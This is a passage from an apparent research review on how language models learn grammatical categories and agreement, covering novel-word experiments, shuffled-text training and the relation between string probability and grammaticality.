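Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025), in *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*, tested word order directly. They showed each of six models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, ten examples with answers, then asked whether sentences were grammatical. Some sentences followed ordinary grammar, such as *a woman reads a chapter*, and their wrong versions swapped the last two words (*a woman reads chapter a*). Others followed an artificial counting rule, such as "put *doesn't* in fifth place", which gives *a woman reads a doesn't chapter*.

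The models were more accurate with ordinary grammar than with counting rules in English and Italian, and the gap was wider in larger models. With invented words, the gap shrank but did not disappear. The units that mattered most for ordinary grammar also influenced the answers on invented words, so these units do not depend on familiar word combinations. However, a model could reject *a woman reads chapter a* without having any class of nouns or verbs, because a sentence that ends in *a* is wrong whatever its other words are.

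### One sentence about an invented word

An invented word has no contexts except those an experimenter supplies. Kim and Smolensky (2021), in *Testing for Grammatical Category Abstraction in Neural Language Models*, adapted the use of invented words from experiments on infants. They gave BERT one sentence for each of two new words. For example, *A blick needs two people* marks *blick* as a noun, and *She dax at the group* marks *dax* as a verb (without an ending). They then hid a word in other sentences, such as *The colonel ___ us to a hotel*, and checked whether BERT gave *dax* a higher probability there than *blick*. Both words are new, so neither has an advantage in frequency.

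Training changed only the embeddings of the two new words, so it could move them among the known words but could not teach BERT any new grammar. The researchers tested every pairing of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, with 400 test sentences for each, and set aside half of these to decide when to stop training.

Accuracy ranged from 67.3% for nouns against adverbs to 88.1% for nouns against verbs, where guessing would give 50%. BERT could therefore use a word in sentences that shared nothing with the sentence it had learned the word from, though not reliably. It also learned slowly, needing 51 passes over the two sentences on average, whereas an English speaker needs to hear *I saw a blick* only once.

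A model could pass this test by learning only that words found after *a* are also found after *the*, without learning a full category of nouns. The example sentence puts *blick* after *a*, and one of the test sentences asks for a word after *the* (*sitting in the ___*). This pattern is evidence about word classes, of the kind that Redington and colleagues' clusters relied on, but it covers only one of the positions that nouns fill. Tests in which people or models give the plural of an invented noun have the same problem. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) uses the sentence *Yesterday a sottle appeared in my garden*, in which *a* shows that *sottle* is a singular noun. That is fine for testing plural endings, but the model never has to work out the word's class from less obvious evidence.

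Words after the test position can also reveal the answer. *LongTail-Swap* (2025), which tests agreement with rare words, usually cuts sentences off just after the last word that marks agreement, because a later word such as *offense* or *offenses* could reveal whether the subject was singular or plural.

More recent models can learn a new word from examples in their input, without further training. In *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran Kim and Smolensky's test this way on Llama-3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, and it scored 64%. Its score improved after they trained it further to use an unfamiliar word from a few examples. The training data consisted of many sets of five sentences, and the sentences in each set shared one word, which was replaced with a placeholder.

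The same study includes another test that models could solve partly by using which words tend to occur together. The model had to decide which of four new words a sentence belonged to, given four example sentences for each. Small models trained from scratch on about as many words as a child hears in a year scored 72% and 77%, about the same as Llama-3 8B and well above the 25% expected from guessing. But if the examples for one word mention snow and mountains, a sentence about a winter holiday probably belongs to that word, whether the word is a noun or a verb. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned syntactic classes.

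### Similarity to known words

Kim and Smolensky pointed out that BERT might succeed by treating a new word like a single known word, without using a syntactic category. They proposed checking whether a whole region of the embedding space works equally well, rather than just one point.

Misra and Kim (2023), in *Abstraction via exemplars?*, ran a version of this check. They repeated the training and followed the new embeddings on a two-dimensional map that also showed 500 known words from each category. New nouns moved towards known nouns and new adjectives towards known adjectives, wherever they had started. The researchers then ran the same test without the training. For each category, they picked 20 random positions from the areas of the map where its known words lay and converted these into embeddings to use instead.

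| Pair | One training sentence per word (%) | Random position among known words, no training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Noun, verb | 88.1 | 81 |
| Verb, adjective | 87.3 | 70 |
| Noun, adjective | 83.1 | 80 |
| Verb, adverb | 78.7 | 87 |
| Adjective, adverb | 71.2 | 93 |
| Noun, adverb | 67.3 | 89 |

Being in the right neighbourhood is enough for BERT to use a word more or less correctly. The comparison also helps to explain the weak results with adverbs. All three pairs that include adverbs did better with random positions than with training, so BERT seems to have a distinct region for adverbs, but training on one sentence often fails to move a word into it. (This assumes that the two studies used similar versions of BERT.)

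Linguists disagree about whether this counts as having a category. On an exemplar account, people store the examples they have encountered and judge a new word by its similarity to them, with no separate category of nouns. On an abstraction account, people form the category and apply rules to it. Misra and Kim argue that the two accounts are compatible, because a network compresses its training examples into its parameters, and this compression can produce behaviour that looks abstract.

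In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) followed the smallest standard GPT-2 model through training and found that behaviour common to a whole class of words appeared before behaviour specific to individual words. They take this as evidence that abstraction plays a key role. But *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) argues that models that only store exemplars can produce the same order, so the order alone doesn't show whether a model has learned abstractions or only stored exemplars.

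A learner that places *wounds* among the nouns will accept it as the subject of *wounds eat theorems*, whether it does so by rule or by similarity, so the disagreement matters less here. The result depends on which similarities the learner uses. If *wounds* is close to *doctors* and *heal* but far from other nouns, the learner will extend the medical topic instead.

### French nouns with a new gender

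Grammatical gender is useful here because in French it often has little to do with meaning. *Bague* ("ring") is feminine and *bracelet* is masculine, so knowing that a new word refers to jewellery doesn't reveal its gender. Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2024), in *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models*, trained an LSTM and a small transformer on 80 million words of French Wikipedia, then added 20 new nouns. They gave each network one to ten sentences that showed a noun's gender and updated the network's embeddings once.

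The learning sentences and the test sentences marked gender in different ways. For example, the network saw a new noun after *j'ai vu la* ("I saw the ..."). The test was then whether it gave *verte* a higher probability than *vert* for "green" after *je ne vois pas de* plus the noun ("I don't see a ..."). Where an adjective or participle had to supply the gender, the researchers used the article *l'* because it is the same for both genders. The table gives the LSTM's accuracy after one sentence.

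| Gender shown by | Tested on | Masculine (%) | Feminine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| article (*le*, *la*) | adjective | 96.5 | 82.4 |
| article (*le*, *la*) | participle | 97.5 | 90.6 |
| adjective | relative pronoun (*lequel*, *laquelle*) | 94.9 | 94.3 |
| participle | relative pronoun (*lequel*, *laquelle*) | 92.5 | 95.6 |

The LSTM averaged 96.4% on nouns it had been trained on, and a single example brought most new nouns close to that level. The transformer learned more slowly, reaching 98.0% for masculine nouns and 88.6% for feminine ones after five examples with articles.

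The researchers also tested 25 native French speakers, who saw one example and completed a sentence. They averaged above 75% when the example included an article. When the answer was *lequel* or *laquelle*, they chose the masculine so often that their accuracy on feminine nouns was close to chance. People and networks share a bias towards the masculine, though not in the same constructions. The comparison is imperfect because speakers may also guess gender from a word's ending, which the networks had no access to.

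The networks also started with useful information about each new noun, because its embedding was the average of two known nouns with similar meanings and opposite genders, such as *bague* and *bracelet*. The embedding was therefore already in a region of nouns with related meanings, and learning only had to move it towards one gender. BERT had a harder task in Kim and Smolensky's experiment, where new words started from random positions. Sukumaran and colleagues report that learning also worked for nouns that began almost exactly balanced between the genders. Their result is good evidence that gender transfers from one kind of agreement to another, but the experiment doesn't show whether a network can learn that a new word is a noun.

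When the transformer learned a feminine noun, the update also changed the embedding of the masculine article *le*, even though *le* wasn't in the learning sentences. Sukumaran and colleagues suggest that the transformer may group nouns, adjectives and articles that occur together, instead of treating gender as a property of the noun.

The spelling of an invented word can give a model clues about its meaning. Wang and colleagues used *dax* as a stand-in for new words with the standard version of Llama-3 8B, and note that the model may infer some meaning from the word's form.

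### Naming a class and using it

The largest models can also answer questions about words, which creates another pitfall in testing them. Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, compared whether models can name an invented word's class with whether they use the word accordingly. They tested models including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek's V4-Flash.

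One experiment was about adjectives such as *asleep* and *afraid*. English speakers say *the cat is asleep* but avoid *the asleep cat*, although *the sleeping cat* is fine. The researchers invented adjectives of this type, such as *asneld*, and ordinary ones, such as *blelming*. The other experiment used invented verbs. Four sentences established that *blesp* meant something like selling, or *brulm* something like hauling. Verbs of giving allow both *gave the ball to him* and *gave him the ball*, but verbs of hauling normally allow only the pattern with *to*.

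When asked for a word's class, GPT-5.4 was right about 19 of 20 adjectives like *asneld* and all 20 ordinary ones, and DeepSeek V4-Flash was right about all 40. Both models also classified all 20 giving verbs and all 20 hauling verbs correctly.

They did much worse when choosing between sentences. The table shows how often each group put the adjective before the noun (*the asneld cat*) instead of after it (*the cat that was asneld*).

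| | Real, like *asleep* (%) | Real, ordinary (%) | Invented, like *asneld* (%) | Invented, ordinary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 78 | 62 | 88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.5 | 95 | 75 | 65 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 62.5 | 97.5 | 70 | 57.5 |

The preference, measured as the gap between the two kinds of adjective, shrank in people from 58 points on real words to 26 on invented ones. In GPT-5.4 it was 72.5 points on real words and 10 points in the wrong direction on invented ones. The figures for people come from an earlier study in which they produced sentences themselves, so the sizes aren't directly comparable. With verbs, GPT-5.4's gap stayed in the right direction but shrank from 22.5 points on real words to 12.5 on invented ones.

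DeepSeek V4-Flash chose the pattern without *to* exactly 50% of the time for both real and invented verbs. The researchers presented each pair of sentences in both orders, so a model that always picked the option in the same position would also score exactly 50%. The result may therefore not be evidence of how the model handles verbs.

Ranking sentences also misled the researchers' first analysis of two models scored by surprisal, Qwen3-32B and the base version of Llama-3.1 8B. For real adjectives, both models almost always gave lower surprisal to the longer form, with *that was*, whichever adjective it contained, so they seemed insensitive to the difference between the kinds of adjective. Bonial and colleagues then measured how much more surprisal rose when a word like *asleep* came before the noun than when its near-synonym did, and found an extra penalty of about 4 bits in each model.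 This is the same subtraction as in the two-by-two test, applied to kinds of adjective.

Bonial and colleagues conclude that models can identify these classes but don't apply them to new words. The class of *asneld* is clear from its spelling, and that of *brulm* from the meaning of the four sentences, so a model can name the class without knowing where the word can go. The classes are also much narrower than noun and verb, and people extend the restriction only partly to new words, which makes the test demanding. These results are compatible with a model that uses new nouns and verbs correctly.

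Some prompts can be answered without knowing a word's syntactic category. In *Verbing Weirds Language (Models)*, Mortensen, Izrailevitch and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 and four other models questions of the form *If I asked you to day it, do I want you to day it?*, with real and invented words in place of *day*. GPT-4 was almost perfect on most kinds of question. However, the answer is yes whatever the word is, and a model can find it by comparing the two halves of the question.

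Prompting can also understate what a model has learned. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) notes that base models, which are trained only to predict the next word, show sensitivity to grammar in their surprisal even though they seem unable to give explicit judgements. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), models chose between a sentence's original last word and a random alternative. They almost always chose the original for news and Wikipedia sentences, but prompting showed no clear preference for nonsense sentences, even though only the original word was certain to have the right part of speech.

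A better check is whether the model puts the word in the right places. Misra and Kim (2024), in *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models*, taught new verbs such as *pilk* to models trained on speech to children, using one sentence per verb. Before studying which sentence patterns the models extended the verbs to, they required evidence that the models treated the new words as verbs. Otherwise, a failure to extend *pilk* to a new pattern could mean either that the model had learned a restriction on the verb or that it had never categorised *pilk* as a verb.

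## How word co-occurrence affects the learning of grammar

Tests on a trained model show what it has learned but not which features of its training text led it to learn this. To find out, researchers train copies of the same network on different versions of a text and compare the results. Several such experiments change which words occur together, the kind of information that Bailly and Gábor want syntactic classes to be independent of. The results suggest that a learner may need some of this information to work out a rule of grammar.

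### Which noun does the verb agree with?

In most English sentences, a verb's subject is the nearest noun before it. A learner could therefore conclude that verbs agree with the nearest noun, and only sentences with an attractor, such as *the dogs in the park bark*, would prove it wrong. Hobbs and McCoy (2026), in *Collocational bootstrapping*, propose that a learner can find the right rule without such sentences. In *the dog on the couch barks*, the word *dog* is more likely than *couch* to occur with *barks*, so the learner can guess that *dog* and *barks* belong together. After many such guesses, it can notice which position the matching noun tends to fill and apply the rule to any noun in that position.

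They tested this on an artificial language with 40 nouns and 40 verbs, each with a singular and a plural form. Every sentence had a subject and a verb, and could also have a phrase such as *by the dancer* before the subject, after it, or both. All the nouns in a sentence had the same number, as in *by the swimmer the singer by the dancer sings*. Each set of 12,000 sentences therefore fitted the rules "agree with the subject", "agree with the nearest noun" and "agree with the first noun" equally well. The networks received each word as a separate symbol, so their input did not show that *singer* resembles *sings*.

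To make a sentence, Hobbs and McCoy picked a verb at random and then a subject from a list of 30 nouns, ranked differently for each verb. The probability of the noun at rank r followed Zipf's law, a pattern common in word frequencies:

f(r) = K / r^α

Here K is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the exponent α sets how predictable the subject is. The nouns in the other phrases came from the same 30, all equally likely. The remaining ten nouns never occurred with that verb in training, so they could be used for testing.

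The formula gives the following figures, ignoring a small effect from the ban on repeated sentences. The last column shows how many bits of information the subject provides about which of the 40 verbs will follow.

| α | Share of a verb's commonest subject | Information about the verb (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 0.4 |
| 1.4 | 41% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 83% | 4.4 |
| infinite | 100% | 5.3 |

A noun in one of the other phrases provides 0.4 bits of information about the verb, whatever the value of α. At α = 0, the subject is therefore no more closely connected to the verb than any other noun in the sentence.

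Hobbs and McCoy trained ten small transformers, each with two layers and about 1.6 million parameters, for every value of α from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.1, and ten more on text in which each verb had only one subject. They tested each network on four sets of 1,000 minimal pairs, each pair consisting of two sentences that differed only in the form of the verb. Every sentence had a phrase on each side of the subject. In two of the sets, the nouns in these phrases differed in number from the subject, so making the verb agree with either the first noun or the nearest one gave the wrong answer.

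| Nouns seen with this verb in training? | Other nouns match the subject? | Low α | α ≈ 1.4 | High α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| no | yes | high | high, starting to fall | lower |
| yes | no | poor | high | approaching 100% |
| no | no | poor | nearly perfect | poor |

The last row is the real test of the rule, because a network cannot get the right answer there by relying on memorised pairs or the wrong noun. Networks passed this test only when subjects were moderately predictable.

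The networks fail at the two extremes for different reasons. With a low α, they can group nouns by number, since all singular nouns occur with much the same verbs, but they have little evidence of which noun in the sentence is the subject. With a high α, they can find the subject easily, but each verb almost always occurs with the same one or two nouns, so they learn those pairs instead of a rule for all nouns. Moderate predictability helps the networks learn which words belong together while leaving enough variety to force some abstraction.

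Maximum likelihood helps to explain why this works. In the training text, any noun in a sentence predicts whether the verb is singular or plural, so number alone does not favour relying on the subject. But at α = 1.4, the subject predicts which verb will appear much better than the other nouns do. A network that learns to use the subject to predict the verb would probably also use it to predict the verb's number. This last step is an inference from behaviour, because Hobbs and McCoy did not examine the networks' internal workings.

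### Speech to children

Hobbs and McCoy then asked whether real speech is predictable to a similar degree. From the CHILDES database, they took 4.7 million utterances addressed to English-speaking children aged up to eight and used a parser to extract 2.8 million subject-verb pairs. For each of the 100 most common verbs, they ranked the subjects by frequency, then averaged the share at each rank across verbs. These averages best fit Zipf's law with an exponent of 1.43, almost exactly the value that worked best for the networks. The exponent was 1.46 in speech to babies under one and between 1.23 and 1.25 in speech to children aged six to eight.

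The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the exponent measures how unevenly a verb's subjects are distributed, not whether different verbs favour different subjects. In the artificial language, every verb has its own ranking of subjects, so the distributions are uneven and also differ between verbs. In speech to children, *you* could easily be among the most common subjects of most verbs, and the parser's subject label normally covers pronouns. If all verbs had the same ranking, the exponent could still be 1.43, but knowing the subject would not help predict the verb. Measuring the mutual information between subjects and verbs would show whether it does.

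Hobbs and McCoy draw no strong conclusion from the similarity of the two numbers. Their sentences had a tiny vocabulary and probably too many phrases between subject and verb, and real text contains some sentences that directly distinguish the rules. Children and networks trained on speech to children still make errors with attractors, so a favourable exponent does not guarantee success. The experiment establishes that a learner without built-in grammar can use this strategy, but it is not evidence that children do.

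### Removing word order or co-occurrence

Another way to measure what each kind of information contributes is to remove it from ordinary text, as *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited* did for verb meanings. The researchers started from syntactic bootstrapping, an idea the psychologist Lila Gleitman put forward in 1990. Children can seldom see what verbs such as *know* or *think* refer to, so they may use the sentences around a verb to work out its meaning. For example, a verb that can precede a whole clause, as *see* does in *let's see if Granny's home*, may describe something in a person's mind.

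Experiments with adults support the idea. Gillette and colleagues (1999) showed people muted videos of mothers playing with their children and asked them to guess a word the mother had said. The viewers identified 45% of the nouns but only 15% of the verbs. Given only information about sentence structure, people identified 51.7% of the verbs.

To train the networks, the researchers made three versions of about ten million words of speech to children: the original, one with the words of each sentence shuffled, and one with new nouns, adjectives and adverbs around each main verb. They trained two kinds of transformer, RoBERTa (a variant of BERT) and GPT-2, five times each on each version. RoBERTa had to fill in a missing verb, as in *can you ___ me more?* GPT-2 had to give the original sentence a higher probability than the same sentence with a different verb of similar frequency.

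Both kinds of network did worst after training on shuffled text and somewhat better after training on text with replaced words. For GPT-2, shuffling lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points on physical verbs such as *push* and by 9 points on mental verbs such as *know*. With nouns, however, replacing the surrounding words lowered accuracy more than shuffling did. Keeping short noun phrases together during the shuffle helped the networks with nouns but not with verbs.

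*Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* repeated the verb experiment with GPT-2 networks and added three kinds of adult language. For speech to children, accuracy was 92.9% on the original text and 13 points lower on shuffled text. The drop was about the same for conversations between adults, 1.2 points larger for Wikipedia and 3.2 points larger for a varied collection of written English. Replacing words lowered accuracy less than shuffling did in all four kinds of language.

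These comparisons do not measure the two sources on an equal scale, because shuffling disturbs nearly every word in a sentence, while replacement changed only 10% of the words in the speech to children and 26% of those in Wikipedia. The opposite result for nouns partly answers this objection, since a shuffle that simply destroyed more information should have hurt nouns more as well. In the original study, the test sentences were also always in normal order, which the networks given shuffled text had not been trained on, so some of their drop in performance may come from the unfamiliar order rather than poorer knowledge of verbs.

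Even so, the shuffled-text networks in the follow-up picked the right verb about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Co-occurrence alone therefore provides much of the information this test requires. It also seems useful early in training. After one pass through the speech to children, the networks trained on the original text scored almost 80% on verbs but less than 60% on subject-verb agreement. In written text, agreement caught up after a few more passes.

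### Co-occurrence with words or with phrases

Function words such as *the*, *in* and *is* can provide information about both sentence structure and the particular words next to them. Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026), in *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, separated these two kinds of information by training GPT-2 networks from scratch on altered versions of English Wikipedia. In one version, each function word depended only on the word after it, so *dog* always had *by* in front of it, whatever its role in the sentence. Other versions chose function words at random, removed them, or moved them away from the edges of phrases.

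The researchers tested the networks on minimal pairs, altered in the same ways and covering a range of grammatical rules. Networks trained on natural English did best, and those trained without function words did worst. A simpler model based on counts of word sequences scored lower than the transformers throughout, but it did better on the version with fixed pairs than on natural English. Fixed pairings between particular words evidently help a model that counts sequences, while a transformer learns more grammar when the same function words mark kinds of phrase.

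The number of different function words also mattered. Replacing each function word with ten invented ones made every form rarer and lowered the scores, but cutting the number of function words from 116 to five did not lower them significantly. Yang and colleagues conclude that function words have to be frequent enough to be reliable and varied enough to be informative, a balance similar to the one between predictable and varied subjects.

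### Training on shuffled text

An earlier, much larger experiment had seemed to show that networks hardly need word order. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa networks on 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia. In some versions they shuffled the words of each sentence, or blocks of up to four words. In another they drew words at random according to their frequency, which also removes co-occurrence. These are counterparts of the shuffled language S(L) and the language of independent draws, U(L).

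They then fine-tuned the networks, or trained them further, on particular tasks using text in normal order. One such task was judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Networks first trained on fully shuffled sentences scored only 3.3 points lower on average than those first trained on normal text. Networks first trained on randomly drawn words scored 18 points lower. The researchers concluded that co-occurrence explains most of the benefit of the initial training.

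That conclusion holds for these tasks, but not for grammar. The table compares one of the tasks with two tests of grammar that involved no further training. The paraphrase task uses pairs of sentences that contain nearly the same words, arranged differently.

| Initial training text | Paraphrase task, after fine-tuning (%) | Agreement with attractors, Wikipedia (%) | Constructed minimal pairs (%) |
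|---|---|---|---|
| Normal order | 94.5 | 91.2 | 88.1 |
| Shuffled blocks of up to four words | 94.3 | 66.9 | 70.7 |
| Shuffled words | 89.7 | 59.0 | 70.7 |
| Randomly drawn words | 58.6 | 65.4 | 50.1 |

On agreement, Sinha and colleagues found that the shuffled-text network did little better than guessing, and no better than the network trained on random words. Scores on the constructed pairs varied widely between training runs, by around 10 points or more for the shuffled versions. On Gulordava's nonsense sentences, the normal network scored 68.7% and the shuffled network 68.1%, but the normal network's score was low and erratic, so we can conclude little from the comparison. Fine-tuning can evidently make up for much of the missing word order when a task needs only a little of it.

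*Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, the 2022 reply, measured how much word-order information the shuffled networks had kept. A probe for which of two words came first was right 80–82% of the time with the normal network, 65–72% with the shuffled one, and 50–53% with a network that received no information about word positions. The researchers describe the probes as extending almost perfectly to new positions, but these scores suggest that the shuffled network kept only part of the order information.

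Some information about word order survives shuffling because of how the text was prepared. Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before splitting them into subwords, so the pieces of each word stayed next to each other. A network could learn from these pieces that neighbouring positions are related. A shuffled short sentence is also quite likely to keep some of its original neighbours. Some words are also more common in short sentences than in long ones, as *thank* is in *thank you*, so a word gives a hint about the length of its sentence. The reply tests this last effect on randomly generated text. The network's internal representations of position showed no pattern when every sentence used the same word frequencies, but a pattern appeared when short and long sentences used different ones.

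The reply also tested harder tasks. On one set, the shuffled network lost 8.1 points on average, even after fine-tuning. One of the largest losses was on a pronoun test with sentences like *Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him*. To work out who *he* refers to, a reader has to know who did the explaining, which English marks by word order. The normal network scored 73.5%, the shuffled one 62.9% and the one without positions 63.1%.

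In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took models already trained on normal text and fine-tuned them on altered English. Larger models adapted better when the alteration followed a fixed rule, but not when it was random. For Qwen2.5, a family of open models, partially reversing each sentence raised perplexity by 5.5% in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and by 2.9% in one with 14 billion. Random shuffling raised it by 33.6% in the smaller model and 39.3% in the larger one. A model can learn to undo a fixed rule, but it can't learn to predict a random order, and a model that predicts normal English better loses more when the order is random. These models had learned English first, so the experiment doesn't show how well a large model would learn from shuffled text alone. Mayer Martins and colleagues, who trained small models from scratch, also found that irregular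 order made languages harder to learn, while reversing sentences made little difference.

### Noun phrases with two modifiers

In English, words before a noun follow a regular order. Speakers say *these two dogs* and *two fluffy dogs*, but not *two these dogs* or *fluffy two dogs*. In *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) tested whether a model would prefer this order without having seen it. They took 100 million words and word pieces of Wikipedia and removed sentences in which one noun had two or more kinds of modifier: a demonstrative (*this*, *these*), a numeral or an adjective. They replaced these sentences with versions that had one modifier per noun, so *these two dogs* became *these dogs* and *two dogs*.

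The models then chose between the normal and the swapped order in 150 pairs. The model with 52 million parameters preferred the normal order in 76.0% of pairs, the one with 110 million in 73.3% and the one with 350 million in 70.0%. The preference was clearest for demonstratives with numerals, at 94% in the two smaller models. It was weakest for demonstratives with adjectives, although people show the strongest preference for this combination in experiments where they learn an artificial language.

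Neither memorised phrases nor the simplest frequency counts can explain this. Adjectives were by far the most common modifier, with 4.2 million examples against 124,000 demonstratives, yet the clearest preference involved demonstratives and numerals. The preferences might also come from how strongly a modifier is associated with a noun. Adjectives are more closely tied to particular nouns than numerals are, and numerals more than demonstratives, so a learner could put the most closely associated word next to the noun. The training text fitted this idea on average, but for individual test items the association predicted the models' choices only 52–54% of the time, and the correlation was slightly negative.

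This is some evidence, but not proof, that the models extend patterns at the level of word classes. The filter did not count ordinary determiners such as *the* as modifiers, so *the two dogs* and *the fluffy dogs* stayed in the training text. A model that treats *these* like *the* could learn the order from those phrases. That would itself be a generalisation about a class of words, learned from neighbouring words as Redington and colleagues' clusters were. It can't be the whole explanation, since *the fluffy dogs* should have helped demonstratives with adjectives just as much. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld leave the source of the preference open. An obvious next step would be to train another set of models without phrases such as *the two dogs*.

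### Context as evidence

Bailly and Gábor's criteria favour classes that carry little information about context. The agreement experiment is evidence that a learner should not ignore context, even if its final classes should not depend on it. The pairing of *singer* with *sings* is contextual information in Bailly and Gábor's sense, because it remains when the words are shuffled, and the networks could not find the subject without it.

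The same artificial text is also a problem for the second idea. All the nouns in a training sentence share the verb's number, so (leaving aside *the*, *by* and *near*) number counts as contextual under the strict definitions and agreement is lost, as it was with *dog barks* and *dogs bark*. But the best networks kept number, used it for nouns they had never seen with the verb, and stopped relying on the particular pairs they had used to identify the subject.

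The networks had to discard habitual pairings of nouns and verbs while keeping grammatical number, and a shuffle cannot separate these two kinds of contextual information. They can be separated by the variety of nouns each links to a verb, since number links a verb to dozens of different nouns and a habitual pairing links it to only a few. When α is high, the networks keep the pairings and fail on new nouns, and Bailly and Gábor's criteria should penalise this failure. Their tolerance μ limits how much a finished class may overlap with context, but it does not distinguish an overlap that holds across many words from one that depends on a few.

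## Grammatical sentences versus probable sentences

Many tests of grammar in language models compare the probabilities of two sentences. This can mislead because a sentence's probability depends on what it is about as well as on its grammar. In an example Futrell gives from GPT-2, the ungrammatical string *Snails died the old* has a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical *The ancient crustaceans expired* has a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁵, so the ungrammatical string is about 64 times as probable.

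Researchers accept results like this one but draw different conclusions from them. Some argue that probabilities can still reveal what a model has learned about grammar if the two sentences are well chosen. Others argue that probability is the wrong kind of measurement. Two studies from 2026 avoid the dispute by looking for grammaticality in a network's internal activations instead.

### Messages and mistakes

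*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, by Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, starts from how text comes about. A writer has a message in mind and either expresses it correctly or makes a mistake. The probability of a string s is the sum over all the ways in which it could have arisen:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

The sum runs over every possible message m, and over g, which is 1 if the writer follows the rules of the language and 0 if the writer makes a mistake. To keep the mathematics simple, Hu and colleagues assume that each message has exactly one correct expression, so they treat *Sam gave presents to the children* and *Sam gave the children presents* as expressing different messages. A string is grammatical if it is the correct expression of some message.

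Their main example has eight strings, which combine *the* or *a*, *moon* or *moons*, and *emerge* or *emerges*. Three are grammatical: *the moon emerges*, *a moon emerges* and *the moons emerge*. The other five can arise only by mistake. The framework assumes that mistakes are rare and that a string containing one still resembles the correct version. If ε is the rate of mistakes and a writer can go wrong in K different ways at each step, then a string that is d mistakes away from the correct expression of m has a probability, given m, of about

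(1 − ε) × (ε/K)^d

Hu and colleagues assume only that people talk most often about one particular moon and least often about several. For illustration, suppose that 90% of messages are about the moon, 9.9% are about some moon or other, and 0.1% are about several moons. Let ε be 0.03 and K be 3, so that each mistake makes a string 100 times less probable.

| String | Grammatical | Most likely message | Probability (%) |
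|---|---|---|---|
| *the moon emerges* | yes | the moon | 87.4 |
| *a moon emerges* | yes | some moon | 10.5 |
| *the moon emerge* | no | the moon | 0.875 |
| *the moons emerges* | no | the moon | 0.875 |
| *the moons emerge* | yes | several moons | 0.106 |
| *a moon emerge* | no | some moon | 0.105 |
| *a moons emerges* | no | some moon | 0.105 |
| *a moons emerge* | no | unclear | 0.002 |

Two ungrammatical strings are about eight times as probable as the grammatical *the moons emerge*, because people rarely talk about several moons. GPT-2 also gives one of them, *the moon emerge*, a higher probability than *the moons emerge*.

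The same model of mistakes also explains why language models almost always write grammatical text yet give many ungrammatical strings higher probabilities than grammatical ones. Hu and colleagues find this combination counterintuitive. In the table, the five ungrammatical strings have a combined probability of about 2%, so a program that drew strings at these rates would seldom write one. It would write the grammatical string *the moons emerge* even less often.

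### Why pairs work better than a threshold

*The moon emerges* is 100 times as probable as *the moon emerge*, which expresses the same message. *A moon emerges* is also 100 times as probable as *a moon emerge*, although the first message is about nine times as common as the second. The general derivation gives the same result. The log-probability of the grammatical sentence is roughly log P(m), and that of the ungrammatical one is roughly log P(m) + log ε plus a constant. Subtracting one from the other cancels log P(m) and leaves only the penalty for the error.

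Comparing the probabilities of a grammatical and an ungrammatical string tests grammar only if the ungrammatical string is very likely to be an attempt at the same message. Hu and colleagues give the example of *Cordelia went to the store herself* and the ungrammatical *He went to the store herself*. A model could reasonably assign a higher probability to the second, because people write about an unnamed *he* far more often than about anyone called Cordelia.

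A pair can also look well matched when it is not. *The moons emerge* and *the moons emerges* differ by one letter, but with the invented numbers the second is almost certainly a slip for *the moon emerges*, and the ungrammatical string comes out as more probable. Hu and colleagues require the two strings in a minimal pair to share a message, which should exclude this case, but in discussing the example they count all seven pairs that are one change apart, including the three with *the moons emerge*. Futrell reports that GPT-2 makes *The keys to the cabinets are rusty* about 3.25 times as probable as *The key to the cabinets are rusty*. This pair has a similar weakness, because the second sentence could equally be an attempt to say that one key is rusty.

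No single probability threshold can separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, because the messages that sentences express vary too much in probability. Sentences also have no maximum length, and longer ones are generally less probable, so a model will give infinitely many grammatical sentences a lower probability than any given ungrammatical string.

Researchers measure how well a score separates two groups with the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means that a perfect threshold exists. Suppose that each mistake lowers a sentence's log-probability by 6.6 bits, as in the table, and that the log-probabilities of messages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 bits. A model would then score the grammatical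 sentence higher in every matched pair but have an AUC of only 0.68. With a standard deviation of 20 bits, the AUC would fall to 0.59, even though the model's command of grammar is the same.

### Three predictions

Hu and colleagues tested three predictions on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. They used a small and a larger model for each language. The English models were GPT-2 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

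The first prediction is that the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair should rise and fall together, because both depend on the message. They were strongly correlated in both languages, though the correlation was generally weaker for pairs whose sentences differed more in meaning, as estimated by comparing sentence embeddings. This supports the claim that the message affects a sentence's probability, but it isn't evidence that the models know any grammar, because a model that ignored grammar altogether would give both sentences of a pair nearly the same probability, and the correlation would be almost perfect.

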